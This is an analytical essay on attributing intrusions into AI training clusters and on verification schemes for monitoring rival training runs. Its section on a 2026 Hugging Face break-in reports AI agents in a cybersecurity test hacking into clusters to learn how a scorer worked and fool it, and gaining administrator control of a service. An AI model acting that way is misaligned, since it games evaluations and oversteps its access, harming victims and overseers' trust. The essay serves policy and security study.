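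In either case, the victim finds a foreign intruder and has to guess why it is there. Buchanan expects officials to be swayed by how much they trust the other state, how important the network is and how dangerous they think hacking is in general, none of which is evidence about the particular intrusion. Even if the motive turns out to be defensive, the intrusion is still dangerous, because the attackers who erased computers at Aramco and Sony needed no more access than a defensive intruder would have had. Kello adds that states in the traditional security dilemma had reliable information about each other's weapons, but in computer networks they are often unsure of both capabilities and intentions.

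### What the clues suggest

Investigators can look at where the implant is, what permissions it has, which tools came with it, what data left the network, and when the intruder was active.

An implant's location is limited evidence of its purpose. An implant on a server that only stores logs suggests monitoring, and one on the machines that control cooling suggests sabotage. But intruders often enter wherever they can and move on from there, and many parts of a cluster, including the job scheduler and even the cooling network, are useful for both monitoring and sabotage.

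An intruder whose account had read-only access could not have tampered with anything through it, whatever they intended. Before ruling out tampering altogether, investigators also have to be sure that they have found every account the intruder used. Wide permissions are much weaker evidence that the intruder meant to tamper, because they may have come with a stolen password.

Software written to alter checkpoints would be hard to explain as monitoring, but most tools are less specific. A remote-access program can read, copy and delete files, as an administrator's own tools can. Finding no destructive software is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attacker may not install it until it is time to use it.

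A defender may be able to infer an intruder's purpose from the data it takes. Copying loss figures suggests monitoring, and copying plans of the cooling system suggests sabotage. Training code is ambiguous, because an agency could use it to judge the rival's methods, imitate them or look for a place to plant a fault. Traffic records may also be incomplete, and they do not show what an intruder read on screen without copying.

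Small, regular data transfers throughout a run look like monitoring. A long silence looks more like an attacker waiting for orders, though a spy may also keep quiet to avoid discovery. A burst of activity during a political crisis is even harder to interpret, because governments want both more intelligence and more military options in a crisis.

All these clues describe the intrusion only up to its discovery. Many implants can receive new instructions or software from their operators. An implant that has read logs for 30 days could receive a program for deleting checkpoints the day after an engineer examined it and found no trace of one. The operators' government can also change its plans without changing the implant. A defender deciding how urgently to act should therefore consider the worst thing the access allows, as well as what the intruder has done so far.

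### Volt Typhoon and the value of the target

In early 2024, three American agencies, CISA, the NSA and the FBI, assessed "with high confidence" that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state, was pre-positioning itself to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war. They published this assessment in a joint advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access*.

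They based this on the group's targets and behaviour, which they considered inconsistent with ordinary espionage. Its victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and included small organisations that served larger ones or important locations. The group repeatedly stole login credentials, in one case probably from three servers over four years, but investigators did not see it take other data. Between thefts it did little except study the network. It had kept footholds in some networks for at least five years. In one confirmed case it had reached an industrial control system and could have reached a second.

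Once inside, the group rarely used malware and relied mostly on stolen credentials and tools already on its victims' machines. An investigator who judged intruders by the software they left behind would have found very little, even though the agencies considered these victims likely targets for attack. *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, interprets the campaign as a way to delay American forces in a crisis by threatening the civilian services they depend on.

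A water company has few secrets that a foreign government would want, so an intruder who stays in its network for years is probably not there to spy. A defender can't reason the same way about a training cluster, which contains some of the information a rival government most wants and is also an obvious target for sabotage. The intruder's behaviour still gives some evidence of purpose. An intruder who spent weeks collecting passwords and ignored the logs, test results and checkpoints would look more like Volt Typhoon than like a spy. But one who read the logs could be either a spy or a saboteur, since a saboteur would also want to know how the run was going.

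### How much one clue should change the estimate

Suppose the defender, before examining the implant, thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the intruder is preparing sabotage and an 80 per cent chance that it is only monitoring the run. Investigators then find tools that can change or delete files. Assume such tools turn up in 90 per cent of sabotage cases and, because spies also use general-purpose tools, in 60 per cent of monitoring cases.

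Out of 100 intrusions like this, 20 would be preparation for sabotage, and 18 of those would involve the tools. The other 80 would be monitoring, and 48 of those would involve them. The tools would therefore appear in 66 cases, 18 of which would be preparation for sabotage, so finding them raises the probability of sabotage preparation only from 20 to 27 per cent.

If only 10 per cent of spies carried such tools, the same discovery would raise the estimate to 69 per cent. The starting estimate also matters. An official who distrusted the other country enough to start at 50 per cent would end at 60 per cent on the same evidence, so two officials could agree on the findings and still disagree about what to do.

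A defender can also easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose the defender finds that the intruder had an administrator's permissions and had placed the implant on a machine that controls jobs. Treating each finding as independent evidence, as strong as the tools, would raise the estimate to 46 per cent. But if the tools, the permissions and the placement all followed from the theft of a single administrator's password, the estimate should still be 27 per cent.

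These percentages are invented, and a real defender would have little data for estimating them. The calculation also leaves out theft and intruders who do not work for a state.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how long it can take to learn who an intruder is and what they wanted. Three days after the break-in ended, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had entered several of its internal clusters. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and used AI to reconstruct the events in hours instead of days, but it did not know which model the agents ran on and did not name a culprit.

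*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and OpenAI's technical report on the incident describe the rest of the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
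| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their findings on the motive |

The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers as honestly obtained. Many news reports had assumed instead that the agents broke in to steal the answers.

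To establish this, the three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but there was so much text that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they considered unreliable.

Few victims of a foreign intelligence service would have this much help. Hugging Face learned the intruder's identity because OpenAI discovered it and came forward. A government would be unlikely to come forward or to hand over its officers' reasoning. The findings on motive came 44 days after the break-in ended. If the developer in the example waited that long from day 60, it would learn the motive about five weeks after the run was due to finish.

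Neither a government nor anyone at OpenAI ordered the Hugging Face break-in, so a defender who considers only foreign spies and saboteurs could be wrong about the intruder from the start.

### When one state has several aims

An implant may also have more than one purpose. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers how the United States should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. It recommends developing a technically sophisticated way to track what goes into AGI and how well frontier systems perform. In the same list, it advises policymakers to prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first", and to run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing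 AGI.

These are a think tank's proposals, and they also include diplomatic channels with China. But a government could adopt them all together. Its agencies might then use a single foothold in a Chinese cluster to follow progress now and keep the options of theft and sabotage for later. The officers running the implant might not know which of these their government would eventually choose. A Chinese official who read the list would have good reason to doubt any assurance that an American implant was only for monitoring.

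### Choosing a response

The defender usually has to act before it knows what the implant is for. It can watch the intruder, evict it, pause the run and check for damage, return to an earlier checkpoint, protest to the government it suspects, or combine several of these.

Observing the implant may reveal what the intruder is after. This is fairly safe if the implant can only read the logs, but risky if it has wider access. OpenAI staff ran the same risk, though they had not set out to study an intruder. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity by agents taking the same kind of test. Staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked a shared software service offline, and investigators then found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

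Eviction makes sense whatever the intruder wants. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. Replacing credentials matters because an intruder like Volt Typhoon can return with a valid password even after engineers have removed all of its software. But eviction alerts the intruder that it has been discovered, ends the chance to learn more, and doesn't repair damage already in the model.

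#### Whether to go back

Returning to the last checkpoint from before the intrusion removes any changes the intruder made to the weights. In the example, this means repeating 30 days of training, which costs the $72 million calculated earlier. If using a corrupted model would cost the developer $1 billion, going back is cheaper on average than carrying on when the chance of corruption is above 7.2 per cent.

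The 27 per cent calculated earlier is the probability that the intruder was preparing sabotage. The chance that the model has been corrupted is lower, because an intruder who prepares sabotage may never carry it out. If one in four such intruders had corrupted the model by day 60, the chance of corruption would be 6.8 per cent, and it would not quite be worth going back. If one in three had, the chance would be 9.1 per cent, and going back would be the better choice.

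The $1 billion loss is also only an assumption. For a model with few important uses, the loss might be $200 million, and the chance of corruption would have to exceed 36 per cent. For a model that will write military software, the loss might be $10 billion, which would lower the threshold to 0.7 per cent. If finishing a month late also cost the developer $100 million in lost business, the threshold in the original example would rise to about 17 per cent.

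Going back to an earlier checkpoint also works only if the developer knows when the intruder arrived. Volt Typhoon's longest known footholds lasted about 26 times as long as the whole example run. If the intruder was there before training began, the developer may have no checkpoint it can trust and would have to check the code and data before starting again.

#### Whether to check first

Pausing to check the model is much cheaper than going back. At $2.4 million a day, a three-day pause costs $7.2 million. Suppose the available integrity checks would detect half of all corruption and never raise a false alarm, and the developer goes back only if the checks find something. The table gives the average total cost of each choice, assuming the developer has already evicted the intruder.

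| Chance that the model is corrupted | Carry on | Pause and check | Go back at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $13 million | $72 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $34 million | $72 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $61 million | $72 million |
| 20% | $200 million | $114 million | $72 million |

Checking has the lowest expected loss when the chance of corruption is between about 1.6 and 12 per cent. Above that range, a clean result is not reassuring enough, because the checks would miss half of all corruption. The chance of detecting a carefully hidden backdoor might be far below half, which would narrow the range.

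#### Whether to protest

A protest does not repair the model, requires the government to name a culprit, and may reveal how the defender found the implant. A government that is sure who broke in but unsure why could object to the intrusion without claiming it was preparation for an attack.

In CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), Hannas and Chang make a similar distinction when discussing the allegation that a suspected Chinese operative targeted Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. They argue that evidence of an attempted intelligence operation is not in itself evidence that anyone stole technology. Different kinds of wrongdoing need different proof and different remedies, and a government that confuses them may do harm without improving security.

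### Whether discoveries lead to conflict

Scholars disagree about how dangerous such discoveries are. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a roundtable on Buchanan's book (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), reviewers praised the book's account of how intrusions work, but some doubted that intrusions would cause states to escalate.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, pointed out that states hit by disruptive attacks or major spying campaigns had responded with sanctions or other limited measures, or not at all. He also thought intruders had good reason to keep spying, since a failed attempt at sabotage exposes methods they could otherwise keep using to collect information. An agency that attacked a training cluster would probably lose its view of the run. That would be a strong reason for restraint while the run seemed tolerable, but a weaker one if the agency's government had decided that the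 model must never be finished.

Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of computer security, questioned the common belief that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. She argued that the advantage depends on the two sides and the systems involved. She also noted that alarm about intrusions benefits officials who want bigger budgets and companies that sell security products. Nina Kollars, a scholar of military technology, suggested that a state may hold back when it cannot tell whether another government or an independent hacker is responsible for an intrusion.

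Buchanan replied that security dilemmas depend on what policymakers believe, whether or not they are right. He accepted that no state had ever answered a cyberattack with a physical strike, but he gave two examples of officials misreading intrusions. In the late 1990s, the US deputy defence secretary told Congress that a Russian spying campaign meant the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". In 1998, senior officials feared that a break-in at American military networks was the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers, but the intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun.

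Several studies support the critics. A Cato Institute analysis of cyber operations between 2000 and 2016 found few aggressive attacks aimed at a decisive effect, and concluded that attacks did not lead to further attacks. In six war games described by the Council on Foreign Relations, none of the American teams responded to large cyberattacks, even though the organisers had told them who was responsible. Players were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to launch a cyberattack, because they feared escalation. *What do we know about cyber escalation* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) went further, concluding from simulations and surveys that cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis.

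This evidence is weakest for the most dangerous situations. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) notes that nobody has seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear powers of similar strength, and finds no research basis for confidence that they would calm one. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), which Jervis co-wrote, argues that cyber conflict can ease tensions in quiet times but tempts states to strike early when war seems likely. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which Buchanan co-wrote, considers a crisis between the United States and China in which one side might use force after finding what looks like preparation for a major cyberattack.

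A developer's government can therefore reasonably expect a restrained response when relations are fairly calm, whether it finds a rival's implant or the rival finds one it planted. It should be less confident if the two countries are close to war, or if either believes the training run could decide which of them dominates the other. Few known intrusions, if any, have seemed to matter that much.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

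The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would make the threat of sabotage a deliberate policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a ladder of increasingly hostile acts, which starts with spying on a developer's staff and buildings, then rises to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want each side to make its readiness to sabotage clear in advance, so that the other does not misread an attack and escalate needlessly.

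They put stealing weights at the same level as secretly degrading a training run, although theft leaves the owner's model intact. The reason, according to a comment apparently written by one of them below an article criticising the proposal, is that theft, like sabotage, narrows the capability gap between two states. On this view, an agency that copied a checkpoint just to test it would already have gone beyond spying.

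Even with an agreed escalation ladder, a defender that found an implant would still not know which step it belonged to, because the same implant could be used for spying, theft or covert sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also note that the unpredictability of training helps hide many attacks. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault is not warned by it.

In AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that the spying this policy depends on could itself cause escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying, yet failed missions still nearly led to dangerous confrontations. It is unclear whether the United States and China would tolerate each other's spying on AI. Arnold also describes how fear could build on itself, since a state that is close to superintelligence and expects its rival to attack may attack first.

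Wildeford and Delaney compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is clear and the victim can almost certainly retaliate, whereas AI progress is gradual, so there is no obvious point at which a rival should act. Sabotage might also fail, because a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. A state can also deter saboteurs. The 2018 US nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might make China hesitate to sabotage an American project. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that deterrence based on clear signals suits cyberspace badly, partly because the purpose of an operation is often ambiguous.

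Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these critics judge the proposal by the wrong standard. It relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. The risk of losing the project is therefore a deterrent even if no one can tell who carried out the sabotage. They propose one fairly definite limit, on AI systems that do AI research with no human involvement, and argue that deterrence can work even when limits are vague. They attribute the danger of escalation to the race to build superintelligence, which they say would frighten rivals with or without their policy. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder and inspections would reduce that danger.

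Their point about attribution is a good answer to the objection that anonymous sabotage cannot deter. It is less helpful to a government that has just found an implant, because that government still has to decide whether sabotage is coming and from whom. Inspections might reduce the need for spying, but the two sides would have to agree to them first.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. If they are right, preparation for sabotage is probably common and is weak evidence that anyone has decided to attack. In the earlier example, a defender who accepted this might start at 50 per cent and reach 60 per cent after finding the tools. If only one in 20 intruders who prepared sabotage went on to corrupt the model, the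 chance of corruption would be just 3 per cent. The defender would then lose least by evicting the intruder, pausing the run and checking the model, and going back to day 30 only if the checks found something.

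## Whether access can be limited to watching

Since it is so hard to tell from an implant what it is for, both sides might prefer access that allowed only watching. A spy could try to limit its own access in this way, or the two governments could agree on what inspectors may see.

### Restraint by the spy alone

An agency could collect only logs and build its implant without tools that alter data. This would reduce the risk of an accident like the one Snowden described in Syria, and it might reassure a defender who found the implant. In the earlier example, investigators found tools that can change files in 90 per cent of sabotage cases and 60 per cent of monitoring cases. They would therefore find no such tools in 2 of the 20 sabotage cases and 32 of the 80 monitoring cases, so finding none would lower the estimated chance of sabotage from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

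Finding no tools would stop being reassuring once saboteurs knew that defenders relaxed when they found none. Saboteurs would then also leave the tools out, and install them when the order came. If tools were missing from 40 per cent of both kinds of intrusion, their absence would not be evidence of either kind, and the estimate would stay at 20 per cent.

The agency also cannot convincingly reassure the defender that it is only watching. If it tried before the implant was discovered, it would have to admit that the implant exists, and the defender would then remove it. After discovery, an assurance would carry little weight, because a government preparing sabotage would give the same one. Handing over the implant's source code would expose the agency's methods and still not prove that the agency had no other foothold or could not send the implant new software.

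A defender can verify limits in its own systems, such as an account that can only view a separate copy of the logs. But an intelligence agency using that account is free to take over a more useful one if it later finds one. Both sides can trust a limit only if the watched side controls or can examine the system that enforces it, which requires the watched side's consent.

### One-way links and meters

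Wasil and colleagues sort ways of checking on a rival by whether the rival has to agree. Inspections require its permission, and reporting by chips also requires rules for chipmakers. Most of the equipment for such checks on AI still consists of designs and small experiments.

The simplest device is a one-way link, or data diode. The developer copies agreed measurements, such as the step number and the loss, to a machine that sends them by laser through an optical fibre. The inspectors' machine has a detector but no laser, so it cannot send a command back. Naci Cankaya's working draft, *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, uses a similar link in the opposite direction to let inspectors send requests into a sealed room on the developer's site. Both sides can have the optical parts examined in a laboratory to confirm that they contain no processor.

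The example run's logs need about 270 bits a second. A link limited to 1,000 bits a second would carry them easily, but would take about 500 years to carry the 2 terabytes of weights. The same link could carry a short description of a training method in minutes, so the developer also has to control what it sends. But the inspectors see only what the developer sends, and a developer could invent a convincing loss curve.

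Meters would give outside monitors readings that do not come from the developer. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that record power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and taps that copy a random sample of the data passing between machines. Secured computers then compare the readings with the work the developer has declared. If the chips draw more power than that work needs, they may be doing something else as well.

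A simple power meter cannot alter the run or read the weights. A tap between chips is more intrusive because the traffic there can include pieces of the weights. Precise measurement might also require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign hardware close to the chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes routing all traffic in or out of the data centre through a gateway at its edge. The gateway overwrites spare fields in which a sender could hide a message, releases the data on a fixed schedule so that timing carries no signal, and calculates hashes of the contents. Inspectors receive only the hashes. A passive splitter, an optical part that divides the light in a fibre, gives the developer a copy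 of everything the inspectors receive. The inspectors can later pick a hash and require the developer to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but the design still needs testing and would not stop all secret traffic. They estimate that a developer serving users from 200,000 chips could, at worst, hide about 40 megabits a second in small variations in the model's answers, enough to send out the example model's weights in under five days. A cluster used only for training would not have this leak.

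### Committing to checkpoints and repeating the work

Inspectors can test the developer's claims by repeating part of the training. Suppose the developer of the example run declares the number of parameters, the planned number of steps and the hashes of its code and data. It also lets inspectors equip a sealed room on its site with 1,000 chips and no network connection to the cluster. The following procedure adapts one in *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking that someone really carried out the training they reported. Each day:

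1. The training program saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, about 58 in all, and calculates the hash of each. It also records which data each stretch used.
2. The developer combines the day's hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one short hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The developer gives the final hash, the root, to the inspectors.
3. The two sides then choose a stretch at random. Each commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the two numbers together determine the choice.
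4. The developer copies that stretch's first checkpoint, code and data into the room. Computers there confirm that they match the commitments.
5. The computers repeat the 250 steps and compare the result with the checkpoint the developer committed to for the end of the stretch.
6. The inspectors leave with a pass or a fail. The developer keeps the checkpoints it needs for its own purposes and deletes the others.

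The second step must come before the third, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could do that stretch honestly and falsify the others. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for checking training, also requires the trainer to commit to the end points before anyone draws the sample, so that the trainer cannot replace them afterwards. The shared draw also protects the developer, because inspectors cannot keep asking for whichever stretch interests them most.

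One stretch takes 3 × 10²² operations. At the speed assumed for the example cluster, the room's 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they finish it in just under 21 hours and can check one stretch a day. The checkpoints take up about 0.8 petabytes before each daily deletion, compared with 56 petabytes if the developer kept them all until the end.

No weights need to leave the site. The 14-terabyte checkpoint moves from one part of the developer's premises to another, and nobody can reconstruct it from a hash. With 32-byte roots, the inspectors take away little more than two kilobytes over the whole run. They also cannot corrupt the model through the room, because the room's computers hold only a copy and nothing returns to the cluster.

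A pass proves that the committed code and data turn the first checkpoint into the second. Repeated passes show that a run of the declared size is taking place and how far it has progressed. The table gives the chance of catching a developer who falsified some of the run's 4,000 stretches, spread evenly over the 69 days.

| Falsified stretches | One check a day (1,000 chips) | Ten checks a day (10,000 chips) |
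|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 17% |
| 40 (1 per cent of the run) | 50% | More than 99.9% |
| 200 (5 per cent) | 97% | More than 99.9% |

One check a day is enough to expose a developer who has faked much of a training run, but it would probably miss a single altered stretch, which could be enough to plant a backdoor. A foreign government that only wants to know the run's size and progress may accept that limitation.

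### When an honest run does not repeat exactly

The procedure is simplest if repeating a stretch of training gives exactly the same weights, but in ordinary training, rounding makes the results differ. *SciCheck* measures the gap between the two results as a proportion of how far the weights moved during the stretch.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the gap by fixing the order of every addition and of the training data. They pre-trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 chips, with a hash for every step, and released software that repeats any step exactly on a single machine, even one with a different kind of processor. The sealed room needs this property because its 1,000 chips would have to reproduce the order in which 50,000 chips had added the numbers.

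Donaghy and colleagues put the time needed for exact results at about five times that of well-optimised ordinary training, which would stretch the example run from 69 days to 347. Repeating the work on the same kind of hardware is easier. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact repetition of all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Cankaya and colleagues also point to software from DeepSeek that gives repeatable results with reportedly little loss of speed. In comments on Cankaya's working draft, one critic replied that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the training software breaks exactness, and that any update could introduce one. None of these papers demonstrates the method on a run as large as the example.

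Even with exact software, an honest developer could fail a check, because a server with silent data corruption would produce a checkpoint that healthy machines could not reproduce. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how they would investigate a failure, disclosing more until they can attribute it to error or malice. The critic thought this was the weakest part of the plan, because a cheat could hide among false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms.

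### What a passed check leaves open

Repeating a stretch of training shows how the developer trained the model but reveals little about what the model can do. Inspectors could use the same room to run agreed tests on a checkpoint and release only the scores. The hash would resolve one difficulty that Scher and Thiergart identified, which is proving that the tested model is the declared one. But the limits of such tests, and of testing an unfinished model, would remain.

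The checks also do not rule out other training. Baker and colleagues describe a method called compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the computation in the declared run and compare it with what the chips could have done. They consider it suitable where fairly large errors are acceptable. If the inspectors' estimate of the example cluster's capacity were 5 per cent too low, the developer could hide 6 × 10²⁴ operations, one and a half times the estimated computation behind DeepSeek-R1. The calculation would also omit chips at any site the inspectors did not know about.

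### Reports from the chips

Chip-based reporting could reduce the first of these gaps. Wasil and colleagues define it as automatic notification when somebody uses a chip for an unauthorised purpose. In Baker and colleagues' version, the chip checks at start-up that it is running approved software. The software records which code and data the chip uses, and the chip signs this record with a secret key stored on the chip. Inspectors verify the signatures and look for work that the developer did not declare. If a trusted computer does the comparison, the inspectors don't need to see the code or data.

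*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a related feature of existing processors called an enclave, a protected area meant to keep its contents safe even from the machine's operator. The enclave loads recorded weights, rejects them if their hashes do not match, repeats a block of training and returns a pass or a fail. This serves the same purpose as the sealed room without requiring a separate building, but both sides have to trust the processor.

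Baker and colleagues doubted in 2025 that security features in current and forthcoming AI chips would withstand a hostile state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the technology. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could forge its reports. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Attaching an extra processor to existing chips might be quicker, and Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years.

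Some of these designs allow control as well as reporting. A chip could slow itself down unless it regularly received a new licence, so whoever issued the licences could stop the run by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer's own government issue the licences while inspectors watch, so that the inspectors have no veto. A developer who agreed to reporting would need to be sure that the chip contained the agreed design and no hidden off switch.

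### Inspection equipment as a foothold

The same worry applies to anything inspectors install. Baker and colleagues warn that taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. By agreeing to the installation, the host would then have given the rival a way to spy on or sabotage the site from inside without breaking in.

One answer is to let everyone see how the equipment works. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that are identical for all parties. The watched side would oversee manufacture, scan the finished devices and take some of them apart. In *Part III* of a study of processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that rival countries design the equipment jointly and justify every choice to one another. This would make a deliberate weakness harder to slip in, because its designer would have to explain it.

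Countries that could not work together might each build a processor to the same specification and pass everything through both. In one arrangement, the device would lock if the two outputs differed. A secret instruction in one processor would then be hard to use for theft, but either country would have a new way to cause a shutdown, by deliberately making its processor's output differ.

Checking finished devices has limits too. Aarne and Petrie propose intensively testing about one device in a thousand. The chance of testing at least one altered device would be 63 per cent if an attacker had altered 1,000, but only 0.1 per cent if the attacker had altered one. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to extract a model, so random testing protects better against a plan to disable a whole cluster than against theft of the weights. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*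 (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single safeguard against tampering during design and manufacture is sufficient.

Cankaya's draft therefore does without a complex chip that two hostile states would both have to trust. Each side trusts only its own processors, and simple optical parts control what passes between them. If the inspectors' device sends anything except the expected hashes, the developer sees it on the copy from the splitter. A second device, controlled by the developer, receives the signal and retransmits it, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. The inspectors use another splitter to check that this device has not changed the hashes.

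Physical isolation similarly protects the sealed room. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the developer controls the walls, cables and doors and decides what may leave. Baker and colleagues add that the developer's staff could always accompany inspectors, as escorts have done in nuclear arms control. The room would contain weights, training code and data, so it would need stricter protection than most of the site. Even a short leak could give away a training method, so the room should output only a pass or fail.

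The developer can verify more about this arrangement than about a spy's promise. It can confirm that the room has no cable to the cluster and that a splitter only divides light. It would be less sure about a processor attached to every chip, or a gateway that carries all traffic and could halt it by failing. A developer that fears sabotage most is safer with a sealed room and a copied checkpoint than with equipment connected to the running cluster.

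Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of work, but pointed out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately if a government let them in. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

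### What spies would still be wanted for

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous models need less computing power, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Watching declared sites remains feasible for longer, and most of the proposals they reviewed focus on it. Intelligence agencies would do most of the searching for undeclared sites. Aarne and Petrie expect agencies to keep looking for violations, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on them to help locate chips. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections, too, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

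Governments would still want to know what a rival planned to do with a model and whether the rival was trying to deceive the inspectors. An agency is unlikely to learn either from a declared cluster's logs, so it would have less reason to enter the cluster, though new training methods would still be a reason to do so.

An implant on an inspected cluster would therefore look more threatening. Suppose inspections removed the motive for 60 of the 80 monitoring intrusions in the earlier example and didn't affect the 20 sabotage cases, leaving 20 of each. The defender would then put the chance of sabotage at 50 per cent instead of 20 per cent before examining the implant.
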